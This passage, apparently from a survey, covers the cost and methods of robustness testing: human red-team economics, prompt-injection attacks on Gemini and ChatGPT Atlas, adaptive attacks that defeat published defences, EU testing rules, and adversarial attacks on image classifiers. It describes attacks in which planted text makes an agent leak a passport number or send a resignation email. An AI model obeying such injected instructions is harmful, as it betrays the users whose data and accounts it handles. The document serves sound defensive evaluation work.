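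At $60 an hour, seven hours of work costs $420. That is a small sum for defeating some of the best safeguards of the time, even if the real rate for such an expert is several times higher. Human testing is thought expensive partly because of set-up and grading, and partly because a test that finds nothing costs far more than one that succeeds.

Suppose a tester has the same chance of success in every hour and finds a jailbreak after $T$ hours on average. The probability of finding nothing in $t$ hours is then $e^{-t/T}$. After 100 hours without success, testers can rule out only an average of 33 hours or less at about 95% confidence, since a system that weak would survive 100 hours at most about 5% of the time ($e^{-3}\approx 0.05$). To support the claim that a system takes an expert 1,000 hours on average to jailbreak, they would need to search for about 3,000 hours without success, which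 costs $180,000 at $60 an hour. The search time needed grows in proportion to the robustness being claimed, so better defences make human testing more expensive.

Assuming that testers have a constant chance of finding a failure overstates the evidence from long tests, because people run out of ideas and their last hundred hours add less than their first hundred.

### Whose hours, and what they already know

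The number of hours a test took is hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing, because skill varies widely even among people who volunteer for this work. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 11 challenges that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box held in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took an active part. About 98% of those 217 solved the introductory challenge, and about 34% solved the last one. Among the ten professionals in the network test, the number of valid findings ranged from 3 to 13.

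A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a skilled tester needs 10 hours on average to break a certain system and a weaker one needs 1,000, that they work independently, and that each has a constant chance of success per hour. The chances of several testers working at once add up:

- Two skilled testers have a combined rate of 0.2 successes an hour, so the first success comes after 5 hours on average, or 10 hours of paid work.
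- Adding eight weaker testers raises the rate only to 0.208. The first success comes after 4.8 hours, but with ten people working that is 48 hours of paid work.
- Ten weaker testers with no skilled ones have a rate of 0.01 and need 100 hours, or 1,000 hours of paid work.

The system is the same in all three cases, and testers could report its robustness as 10, 48 or 1,000 expert hours. Averages over a crowd have a similar defect. Nasr and colleagues warn that weak attackers and people who submit attempts in bulk can make the success rate misleadingly low. On some of their challenges, the share of successful submissions rounded to 0.0%, yet at least one person beat each challenge. The best attacker matters more than the typical one in a security test, since only one person has to find an attack and publish it.

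Testers' hours are also hard to count accurately. Lin and colleagues measured when their testers were typing and found that this active time did not correlate with success. Some testers started automated scans and came back later for the results. One of the two testers with the most valid findings had studied the network from outside before getting access to the test machine, and those hours were not recorded.

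Shared knowledge has a larger effect. The AISI expert who needed only 10 minutes found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the system that took over 7 hours required a new attack. The need for a new attack is better evidence than the 40-fold difference in time that the second system was stronger, because AISI gives only one time for each system and search times depend a good deal on luck. If two systems were equally hard to break and each search had a constant chance of success per hour, one search would still take at least 40 times as long as the other in about 5% of cases.

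AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. That seems right for a novice working alone, but once an expert has published the attack, a novice can copy it. Expert time therefore measures how hard an attack is to discover for the first time, and the protection that difficulty provides can disappear in a day unless the developer fixes the weakness.

What testers learn from attacking one system also helps them attack others. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. One template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the harmful task, succeeded on 45% to 58% of the tested behaviours on three of Google's models. A tester who already has such a template may break a new system in minutes, but most of the work behind that result was done in an earlier campaign against a different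 system.

Testers who share their work within a team can build on one another's partial successes, so the team may find an attack sooner. But if they find none, ten people who each spent 10 hours on the same idea have produced much less evidence than 100 hours suggests. In the network test, most of the ten testers found the same two weaknesses, but nearly all the others were found by only one or two people, which suggests that independent work is valuable. A report of expert hours would have to include at least how many people searched, what they knew at the start and whether they could talk to each other.

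### Specialists and access

A bigger budget doesn't remove every limit on human testing. For example, a company can raise $w$ as much as it likes and still not find enough people who can judge whether an answer about virology is dangerous.

AISI's tests of scientific knowledge show that grading models' answers could become difficult even for experts. On AISI's own open-ended questions, people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models now score up to 60% higher than these experts. The questions were difficult by design, and recognising a good answer may be easier than producing one, but specialists who would get most such questions wrong may not grade a model's answers reliably. For step-by-step laboratory instructions, AISI first scored the models' answers on a ten-point scale and then had some of them tried in a real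 laboratory, where grading one output costs as much as running an experiment.

Few organisations can do this work, so the same ones appear repeatedly. AISI handled appeals in the Gray Swan contest and tested GPT-5.5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI all tested versions of Anthropic's filters. While a team spends a month on one company's system, it is unavailable to other companies.

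Restricted access adds to the shortage. Ahmad and colleagues note that intellectual property or legal concerns can make outside testing impractical, leaving it to the company's own staff. Keeping new jailbreaks secret is reasonable, but it makes results harder to check. AISI does not name the two systems it compared and withholds the details of its most sensitive test tasks, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Access can also end before testing is complete. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, and The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

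### Harm to the testers

Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an attacker and handling disturbing material can lower testers' productivity and harm them psychologically, and they are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. Someone testing whether a model will write abuse about a minority may belong to that minority, and may have been recruited for the knowledge that comes with belonging to it. Ahmad and colleagues don't estimate how often such harm occurs or how long it lasts.

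They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. At least the first two appear in the formula, as a higher $F$ and a higher $w$. Any harm that still occurs does not appear, because the tester bears it, possibly long after the campaign has ended. A campaign that spends nothing on support will look cheaper as a result.

Competitions make this harder to manage, because an organiser with hundreds of entrants working from home mostly can't limit how long somebody works on violent or sexual material, or notice when they are struggling, as an employer can. Nasr and colleagues say that participation in their contest was voluntary and that they told entrants about the risks. Their challenges involved tricking an agent into misusing its tools, which is probably less distressing than trying to obtain descriptions of abuse.

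Ahmad and colleagues hope that automated red teaming will reduce the time people spend on undesirable content. Automation would help most with grading, where one person may have to read thousands of outputs in a row, although someone still has to read a sample to check the automatic judge.

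## Testing again after deployment

A test result applies to one version of a system, with one set of instructions, tools and filters, against attackers with a certain amount of knowledge. All of these change after release, so a company that wants to know how robust its product is today has to test repeatedly. The need to repeat tests is the main economic argument for automation.

### Why results expire

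The most obvious change after deployment is a new model, and a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini language models, and reports that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. This makes sense, because they may also be better at following instructions that an attacker has planted in an email.

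A system can also change while its model stays the same. In one of Google's tests, a user asks Gemini 2.5 to summarise a calendar invitation. The invitation contains a planted instruction to copy the user's passport number, which appears earlier in the conversation, into the description of the shared event. The researchers searched for a single planted text that would work on many different users, and the best one succeeded in 94.6% of the test conversations. When they added a warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private information, the success rate was 6.2%.

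The whole difference came from a short warning in the prompt, which an engineer might later remove for an unrelated reason. For example, it might stop the assistant from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to. Moving the warning might also weaken the defense. On Gemini 2.0, an explanation of prompt injection placed before the untrusted text helped only slightly, and the researchers think its position was the main reason it did so much worse than the warning.

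Adding a tool can matter as much. The same search method succeeded in 53.6% of conversations when the attack came through an email instead of a calendar invitation. Google had trained the model on email attacks but not on calendar attacks. A company that tested its assistant with email alone and then added a calendar could not have assumed that the lower email rate still applied.

If a robustness estimate assumes that attackers don't know how a defence works, it goes out of date when they find out, even if the system hasn't changed. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise whatever the model's tools returned. If the model takes the same action both times, such as sending the same email, the instruction probably came from the retrieved material and not from the user. Nasr and colleagues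 reached an attack success rate of 76% against MELON with an automated search that had no explicit knowledge of this design. When they gave the search a description of the design, it quickly found attacks that made the model act differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Nobody has good data on how quickly test results become outdated in practice. Talluri (2026), an independent researcher, notes in the review *AUTO-ART* that measuring this would require monitoring deployed systems for a long time, and that no academic lab does so at scale.

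### Campaigns and release schedules

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate time for most evaluations of the most advanced models. That is four weeks, about as long as the Gray Swan contest lasted.

Suppose a company starts a four-week testing campaign on the day it releases a new version. If the next version comes out after 13 weeks, the company has a finished test of its current product for nine of those weeks, or 69% of the time. If it releases every four weeks, each campaign ends on the day a new version replaces the one tested, so the company never has a finished test of the version its customers are using.

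Testing before release avoids this gap but delays every release by four weeks. A company that changes its product weekly could keep its schedule only by running four campaigns at once, each with its own testers, and suitable testers are scarce.

Google's researchers found their first successful prompt injections against Gemini by hand, but "quickly found it impossible to scale up evaluations" this way. They attribute this to the fast pace of model development and to the randomness in the system, which means testers must try an attack many times to learn how often it works.

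In practice a company will skip the full campaign for changes that look minor, but the effect of one warning on Gemini shows how easily the company could misjudge which changes are minor.

### The break-even point

Let $H$ be the cost of one human campaign, $A$ the cost of setting up an automated test, and $c$ the cost of each automated run. After $n$ releases, human testing has cost $nH$ and automated testing has cost $A+nc$. Automation is cheaper when

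$$nH > A + nc, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n > \frac{A}{H-c}$$

provided that $c$ is less than $H$. Otherwise automation never pays for itself.

Suppose $A$ is \$200,000, $H$ is \$50,000 and $c$ is \$10,000. Each automated run saves \$40,000, so the two methods break even at five releases, when both have cost \$250,000. After six releases, human testing has cost \$300,000 and automated testing \$260,000. A company that releases monthly reaches that point in under six months, while one that releases yearly needs more than five years.

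Google's work gives some idea of what $A$ and $c$ include. Before running any attack, the researchers had to build simulated tools, invent conversations containing private data, and write a program to check whether the data had leaked. Their published tests cover 12 scenarios, which combine three kinds of private data, two text formats and two sets of tools, with 2,000 prompts per scenario. But a single search was cheap. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash would cost the attacker less than \$10.

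A full set of searches takes much more computation. To limit this, the researchers compared eight defences using three attack methods in only one scenario. Covering all 12 scenarios would have taken 288 searches.

The formula treats $A$ as a single payment, but an automated test also needs upkeep. New tools need new simulations, and an attacker built on last year's language model may be too weak for this year's target. If upkeep in the example costs \$15,000 per release, the break-even point moves from five releases to eight.

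A company may also want to keep some human testing. If it runs a human campaign for one release in every $k$ and automated tests for all of them, the average saving per release is $H-c-H/k$, and the break-even point is

$$n = \frac{A}{H\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)-c}$$

If $k$ is 6, which means two human campaigns a year for a company that releases monthly, the break-even point is about 6.3 releases. Keeping the human campaigns therefore delays it by little more than one release.

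All of these calculations assume that the automated test finds the same failures as the human campaign. Suppose instead that people would find $d$ more serious failures per release on average, and that each one costs the company $L$ if it comes to light after release. In the long run, automation saves money only if

$$H - c > dL$$

In the example, the left side is \$40,000. If a missed failure costs \$400,000, automation stops saving money once it misses one more failure per ten releases than people would. An automated attacker may also find failures that people miss, which would make $d$ smaller or even negative. The company can't learn $d$ from the automated test alone, so it has to run both kinds of test on the same system at least occasionally. For failures that could cost lives, $L$ has no obvious dollar value, and the break-even point is a poor basis for the decision.

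### Rerunning saved attacks

The cheapest way to repeat a test is to save the attacks that worked last time and run them on the new version. The company pays for little more than the computing and the judging, because nobody has to search for new attacks. This is a good way to catch updates that undo earlier fixes, such as when an attack that the developer blocked in March works again in June.

A low success rate on saved attacks is much weaker evidence, especially if the developer has trained the new model on those attacks or similar ones. Google's researchers found that such a rate can be misleading. Their 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model, but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist prompt injection. The researchers then used three methods to search for new attacks on Gemini 2.5. TAP and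 actor-critic use a language model to write and revise attacks in ordinary language, while beam search adds random tokens to a plain request. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best attack from each search extracted a passport number.

| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
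| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The 18% isn't directly comparable to these figures, because the saved prompts covered five tools and three kinds of private data. Still, Shi and colleagues say that without the new searches they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

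An attacker will use whichever method works best, so the results for TAP, which worked best with both tools, matter more than the average of the table's six rows. That average falls from 89% to 42%, but TAP's falls only from 99.9% to 74.1%, and it hardly falls with the calendar tool. Training seems to have mostly stopped the attacks that look like gibberish, while attacks in ordinary language often still work.

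The designers of many published defences made the same mistake of relying on old attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers had typically used saved attacks or standard automated attacks not adapted to the defence, and had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more computing, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

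The failures covered every type of defence they tried:

- Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt. Besides the two that the adapted search beat more than 95% of the time on AgentDojo, there was one against jailbreaks, called RPO, which fell to 98% of attacks.
- Another three train the model on examples of attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo's saved attacks, and an adapted search raised this to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed against 100% of adapted attacks.
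- Four are separate filters that try to detect attacks. The adapted search got past three of them more than 90% of the time. The fourth, PIGuard, did better, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time.
- The last two, MELON and Data Sentinel, depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt and checks whether the model can still repeat it after reading the untrusted text. The attackers got past the check and made the model do a different task from the one it had been given, with over 80% accuracy.

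These results show that a defence can stop nearly all saved attacks and still give almost no protection against an attacker who adapts. A company that retests its product only with saved attacks has the same kind of evidence as the designers of these defences had. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one with its designer's procedure and the attack they thought most likely to work. They also chose the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, so the results don't give a failure rate for defences in general.

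Nasr and colleagues point out that collections of saved attacks are small, so a defence can fit them closely without becoming robust in general. They add that filters can still help stop unsophisticated attackers.

Saved attacks are still worth including in a larger test. In Google's comparison of eight defences and three search methods, attacks optimised against the undefended model did better than newly adapted ones in 8 of the 24 combinations. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback without making the model safe, much like the image defences that spoiled the attacker's gradient. It makes sense to run both the old attacks and new searches, and to report the strongest result for each defence.

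### Continuous testing at Google and OpenAI

Google runs its automated attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Including past versions helps show why success rates change. If a new attack method succeeds more often on the latest model than last year's method did on the old one, either the model has become weaker or the attack has become stronger. Testers can distinguish between these explanations by also running the new method on the old model.

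The same attacks also provide training data. For Gemini 2.5, the researchers used their search methods to find attacks that worked, and had a language model turn these into thousands of variants. To get an example of how the model should have responded to each successful attack, they added the warning to the prompt, kept the responses in which the attack failed, and used a second model to remove any that still followed the planted instruction. Then they trained Gemini on these examples and attacked it again.

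The researchers tested the model with conversations and private data that were not in the training set, and some of the tools were new too. The calendar tool was one of these, and its 94.6% success rate shows that what the model had learned about attacks through email carried over only partly. If the researchers had tested only with tools from the training set, they would have missed this.

The published figures are for the model alone. Products have additional safeguards, so real attacks may succeed less often. But retesting each new model this way won't reveal problems caused by changes to those safeguards.

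OpenAI tests the agent mode of its Atlas browser, in which a language model reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacker can try an attack in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before submitting it. This gives it an advantage over people outside the company, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

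When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to resist it. It also studies how the attack worked to decide whether to change the monitoring, the prompt instructions or other safeguards. In one example, the attacker placed an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen the defences, and by December 2025 all Atlas users had a newly trained agent and stronger safeguards.

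OpenAI says its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, which is some evidence that automated tests can find failures people miss. Its account also shows that a company can run a loop of finding and fixing attacks on a product with real users. However, OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it's unclear how much safer the product became. It also doesn't say what the work cost or how long it took to fix an attack after finding it.

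A loop like this also makes robustness hard to measure. If the company keeps training the agent against the same attacker, that attacker's success rate will probably fall, either because the agent has become robust or because it has learned to resist only the kind of attack this attacker tends to produce. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own automated attacks as a target for defences, presumably for this reason. One remedy is to keep a second attacker, or a group of people, out of the training and use them only for testing.

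Running a full search after every small change would be wasteful, so some researchers propose a quick screening first. Talluri describes a tool that developers can build into their release process so that it runs whenever they change the software. For image classifiers, it measures how well the network separates classes internally, which takes about a thirtieth as long as a standard attack. Talluri reports a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of at least 0.81 between this measure's ranking of models and that of the full AutoAttack suite, which means the two methods put at least nine in ten pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties. The measure was developed on one family of image networks, and nobody has shown that it works for language models. Even where it works, it only ranks models against each other, so the top-ranked model may not be robust.

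### Responding to new attacks

Testing can't find every attack before release, so developers also need to react when somebody else finds one. OpenAI says it can feed techniques it sees real attackers using into the same loop and use the results to improve its defences. It expects that prompt injection will never be fully "solved", and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive by finding and fixing them quickly.

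Fixing vulnerabilities faster can reduce a system's exposure as much as making attacks harder to find. Suppose that after each fix, attackers need 30 days on average to find another attack that works, and the developer then needs 15 days to notice it and release a fix. The system is open to attack for 15 days in every 45, or a third of the time. If the developer responds in 3 days instead, the system is open for 3 days in every 33, or 9% of the time. With a 15-day response, attacks would have to take five times as long to find, or 150 days, to reach the same 9%.

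Fixing vulnerabilities after deployment works best when each successful attack does limited damage. If an attack leaks one user's email, a quick fix protects everybody else, but a fix three days after a jailbreak can't take back usable instructions for a weapon. It also depends on the developer noticing the attack, and an attacker who uses one sparingly and tells nobody may go undetected for months.

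Every fix changes the system, so the system needs another test. An urgent fix leaves no time for a four-week human testing campaign, but an automated test that runs overnight can at least check that the fix stops close variants of the attack and hasn't made old attacks work again.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice gives companies one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be affected, according to their statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law.

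The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* accepts automated tests between full assessments. Companies that sign it commit to "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, and the code gives automated evaluations as an example. These lighter-touch evaluations don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment. The company chooses when to run them, for instance after a set time, at a certain stage of development or when more users get access, and must justify the choice in writing. If the results give cause for concern, it has to test more thoroughly or carry out a full assessment.

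The company must complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market. It must also test how well its safeguards hold up under attack, to the extent that its case for release depends on them. It has to use state-of-the-art methods and consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part. The code lists red teaming as one possible method and requires some open-ended testing, but it doesn't require people to write the attacks. A qualified team could apparently do much of the work with automated attackers if the methods were good enough.

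After release, a company must repeat the full process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The examples cover most of the ways in which a robustness result expires:

- The model has changed materially, through further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs.
- People are using it differently, or companies have built it into different systems.
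- A serious incident or near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier tests were inaccurate, or have made much better tests available.

If the company itself makes a change that triggers a reassessment, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with results from a full assessment.

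A lot depends on what counts as a "material" change. A company that edits one sentence in its model's instructions may not consider the edit material, although in Google's test one warning made the difference between 94.6% and 6.2%. Lighter automated tests could show which small changes have large effects, if they search for new attacks as well as replaying old ones.

A company also doesn't have to send the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have stayed the same since the last report. This exemption is poorly suited to robustness, because attackers may have learned a great deal in those six months. Even if they have, the company must reassess the model only if it has reason to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds, and it may not find out unless it keeps testing.

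## Automated tests for image classifiers

A developer who wants to retest a system after every update needs a test that runs without an expert. Researchers have come closest to this with image classifiers, because the changes an attacker may make to an image are precisely defined and a program can judge the results. Some have built a fixed suite of attacks to run on every defence, and others have built a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence. A separate line of work tries to prove that no attack can succeed.

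### AutoAttack

Ordinary projected gradient descent leaves the tester to choose the step size and the loss, and a bad choice makes the defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, their suite of four attacks, so that the tester has nothing to choose. It uses the same settings on every classifier:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.
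- Auto-PGD with a new loss, described below, aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change is within the limit.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The attacks run in this order, and each one gets only the images that survived those before it.

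Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the limit, or 16/255 when the limit is 8/255, which is enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best picture it has found. The large early steps explore the permitted set, and the smaller later ones refine the best result. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six hand-set versions of projected gradient descent on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks.

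The new loss deals with the classifier whose cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero until somebody divided its scores by a constant. Write $c$ for the score that a classifier gives the correct class, before it converts its scores to probabilities, and $w$ for the highest score of any wrong class. Let $h_1$ and $h_3$ be the highest and third-highest scores overall. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

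$$\text{DLR loss}=\frac{w-c}{h_1-h_3}$$

Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5. The DLR loss is $(8-10)/(10-5)=-0.4$. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decisions or the loss, which is still $-200/500=-0.4$. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss either. The loss is zero when a wrong class ties with the correct one for the highest score, and positive when the classifier makes a mistake.

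Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks with AutoAttack. It found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the designers, who had used projected gradient descent with 180 restarts. The largest drop was from a reported 64.25% to 0%, for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

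The DLR version was the most consistent of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some network. Croce and Hein recommend the suite as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench. The maintainers run it themselves on each network that designers submit. A second column on the leaderboard gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, including adaptive attacks by outsiders. The maintainers say on the project's page that they will gladly add better attacks and that they also accept networks with proofs of robustness. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on evaluations from outsiders and received too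 few.

The leaderboard leaves out three types of defence because the maintainers know of no standard test that measures them reliably. These are the ones most likely to look stronger under a fixed suite than they are:

- Some classifiers have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, for instance because they first round each pixel to one of a few values. The gradient attacks then have no direction to follow, and attacks without gradients are generally weaker. An expert can substitute a smooth function for the rounding step, but has to choose one that suits the defence.
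- Random classifiers may give different answers to the same picture, and their gradients are noisy. AutoAttack has a version that averages 20 gradients per step, and Croce and Hein found lower accuracy with it than the designers of all nine random defences had reported. The hand-designed attacks of Tramèr and colleagues showed that averaging isn't always enough.
- A few classifiers solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture. Computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

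Defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs cause a similar problem, because AutoAttack is designed to change the label but not to evade the detector.

These exclusions make the ranking more reliable but limit it to part of the field. Nearly all the leading entries use some form of adversarial training. RobustBench might not accept a new kind of defence, whose designer would find an independent test most useful. The maintainers acknowledge that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard and plan to lift them when reliable tests become available.

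RobustBench has recorded steady progress among the networks it covers. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, the most robust network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests kept 59.53% accuracy. The top score was 66.56% in 2021 and 73.71% by early 2025. The top scores in early 2025 were 42.67% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10, and 59.64% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, under a tighter limit of 4/255.

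*VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for leaving out ordinary networks, because without them readers can't see how much accuracy on unaltered images robust networks lose. In *VanillaBench*'s measurements, this loss has shrunk over the years but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Searching for an attack

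An expert facing one of the excluded defences would adapt the attack to it. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) observed that experts mostly do this by recombining known techniques. They sorted these techniques into building blocks and wrote a program that searches the combinations.

The blocks belong to three groups. The first contains eight attacks with their settings, such as the number of steps and restarts. The second contains loss functions, including a choice between targeting one wrong class and accepting any wrong class. The third contains changes to the network. The program can remove a layer if its input and output have the same size, or keep the layer and replace its gradient with that of a smoother function. It uses the altered network only to compute the attack, and counts the attack as successful only if the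 resulting image also fools the original network.

The program needs the network's code and parameters, but no description of how the defence works. It proceeds as follows:

1. Try each possible change to the network with a standard attack, and keep the most useful one.
2. Pick a combination of attack, settings and loss, run it on 100 images and record the share it breaks. Do this 64 times, using a statistical model of the earlier results to pick combinations likely to do well.
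3. Keep the best 16 combinations and test them on 200 images. Keep the best 4 of those, test them on 400 images, and keep the winner.
4. Remove the images that the winner breaks, and return to step 2 to find an attack that works on the rest. Stop after three attacks.

Steps 2 and 3 take little compute because the program tests weak combinations on no more than 100 images. One round attacks $64\times100+16\times200+4\times400=11{,}200$ images, counting repeats. Testing all 64 combinations on the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set would require 640,000 attacks. The program also drops any combination that exceeds a time limit, which is between half a second and three seconds per image.

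Yao and colleagues tested it on 24 defences. It broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack did for 10 of them, and the results were similar for the other 14. The table gives the remaining accuracy for some of the defences, all on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, near the top of RobustBench | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Detector that rejects low-confidence answers | 77.64% | 26.87% |
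| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, 4/255 limit | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Random rotation of the picture | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Weak network plus two steps that obscure its gradient | 15.27% | 5.24% |

In the last row, the designers added JPEG compression of the picture and a function that distorts the classifier's outputs. AutoAttack left the same network at 5.15% accuracy without these additions, so they raised its apparent robustness by ten points but barely changed its real robustness. The program showed this by removing the distorting function.

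Two of the large gains required extra computing. Against the detector, the program first reduced accuracy to 39.54% with three attacks, then to 26.87% when the researchers allowed it eight. Against k-winners-take-all, the network whose gradient jumps erratically, the usual time limit left accuracy at 63.56%, which would have led a tester to believe that the defence worked. A limit of 30 seconds per image reduced accuracy to 17.70%, but the search took 26 hours on one graphics processor and running the attack took another 38.

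The program also did worse than AutoAttack on a few defences, by at most 0.37 points, even though its building blocks included all of AutoAttack's attacks. Its search tries only 64 combinations per round, so it can miss a good one.

These results bear on the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Since the building blocks came from experts' published attacks, one would expect the program to do well against defences that those attacks had already beaten. Yao and colleagues therefore compared it with three hand-designed attacks whose key technique was missing from its blocks:

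- The designers of the detector in the table had written their own adaptive attack, which left 36.9% accuracy, or 31.6% in combination with attacks that use only queries. The program's 26.87% was better.
- Tramèr and colleagues had reduced k-winners-take-all to 0.16% at the 8/255 limit by averaging over random shifts of the picture. Yao and colleagues took the attack that works this way out of the set, and the program found another that left 2.31%.
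- On a different detector, the experts had reached 0% by blending each adversarial picture with the original. The program reached 3.07% with a fairly weak attack, which got past the detector because it did not make the classifier suspiciously confident.

A program can do much of the trial and error, and can sometimes find a second way to exploit a weakness that an expert found first. But it can't use a technique that nobody has put into its set. Yao and colleagues accept this limit and expect experts to keep inventing new types of attack. The comparison covers only three cases, and in each, somebody already knew that the defence was weak.

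Searching for an attack and then running it takes longer than running a fixed suite once. On the first network in the table, AutoAttack took 818 minutes. The attack that the program found took 226 minutes to run, but finding it took 761, for a total of 987. The search saves time only if the tester reuses the attack, which then becomes another fixed attack.

### Cheaper suites

AutoAttack itself can take days. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full run on the two leading CIFAR-10 networks takes about 115 and 177 hours, respectively, on one V100, a graphics processor from 2017. Robust networks take longest because every image that no attack fools goes through all four attacks, including the 5,000 queries of Square Attack.

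Much of this computation adds little on a typical leaderboard entry. On one of the networks that Pan and colleagues examined, the DLR attack alone reduced accuracy to 67.78%, using an average of 649 runs of the network per image. The whole suite reduced it to 67.73% using 5,344 runs, so the other three attacks succeeded on five more images in 10,000. They are still worth including because the tester doesn't know in advance whether a network has a misleading gradient, and on such a network Square Attack may be the only one of the four that works well.

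Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, wrote a program, AutoAE, that assembles a suite from a pool of published attacks. It starts with an empty suite $E$ and repeatedly adds the attack $a$, run for $t$ steps, with the highest gain per step:

$$\frac{Q(E+\langle a,t\rangle)-Q(E)}{t}$$

Here $Q$ is the share of images that at least one attack in the suite breaks. Suppose attack A breaks 400 of 1,000 images in 50 steps and attack B breaks 500 in 100 steps. A breaks 8 images per step and B only 5, so A goes into the suite first. If B breaks 150 of the 600 remaining images, its rate falls to 1.5 per step, and an attack C that breaks 90 of them in 25 steps, or 3.6 per step, goes in before B.

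An attack never adds more successes to a larger suite than to a smaller one, since the larger suite may already have broken some of the same images. This property guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate that any suite from the same pool could reach in the same number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the network and images on which AutoAE built the suite, so the suite's performance on other defences has to be tested.

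For that experiment, the researchers used old networks, ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, to build one suite for each of the two usual measures of the size of a change. They then ran the suites without adjustment on 45 leading defences. The suites matched or beat existing ones in all but one case, and beat the best known result in 29. Most of the improvements were tiny. The leading network's accuracy fell from 66.56% to 66.53%, a difference of three images in 10,000.

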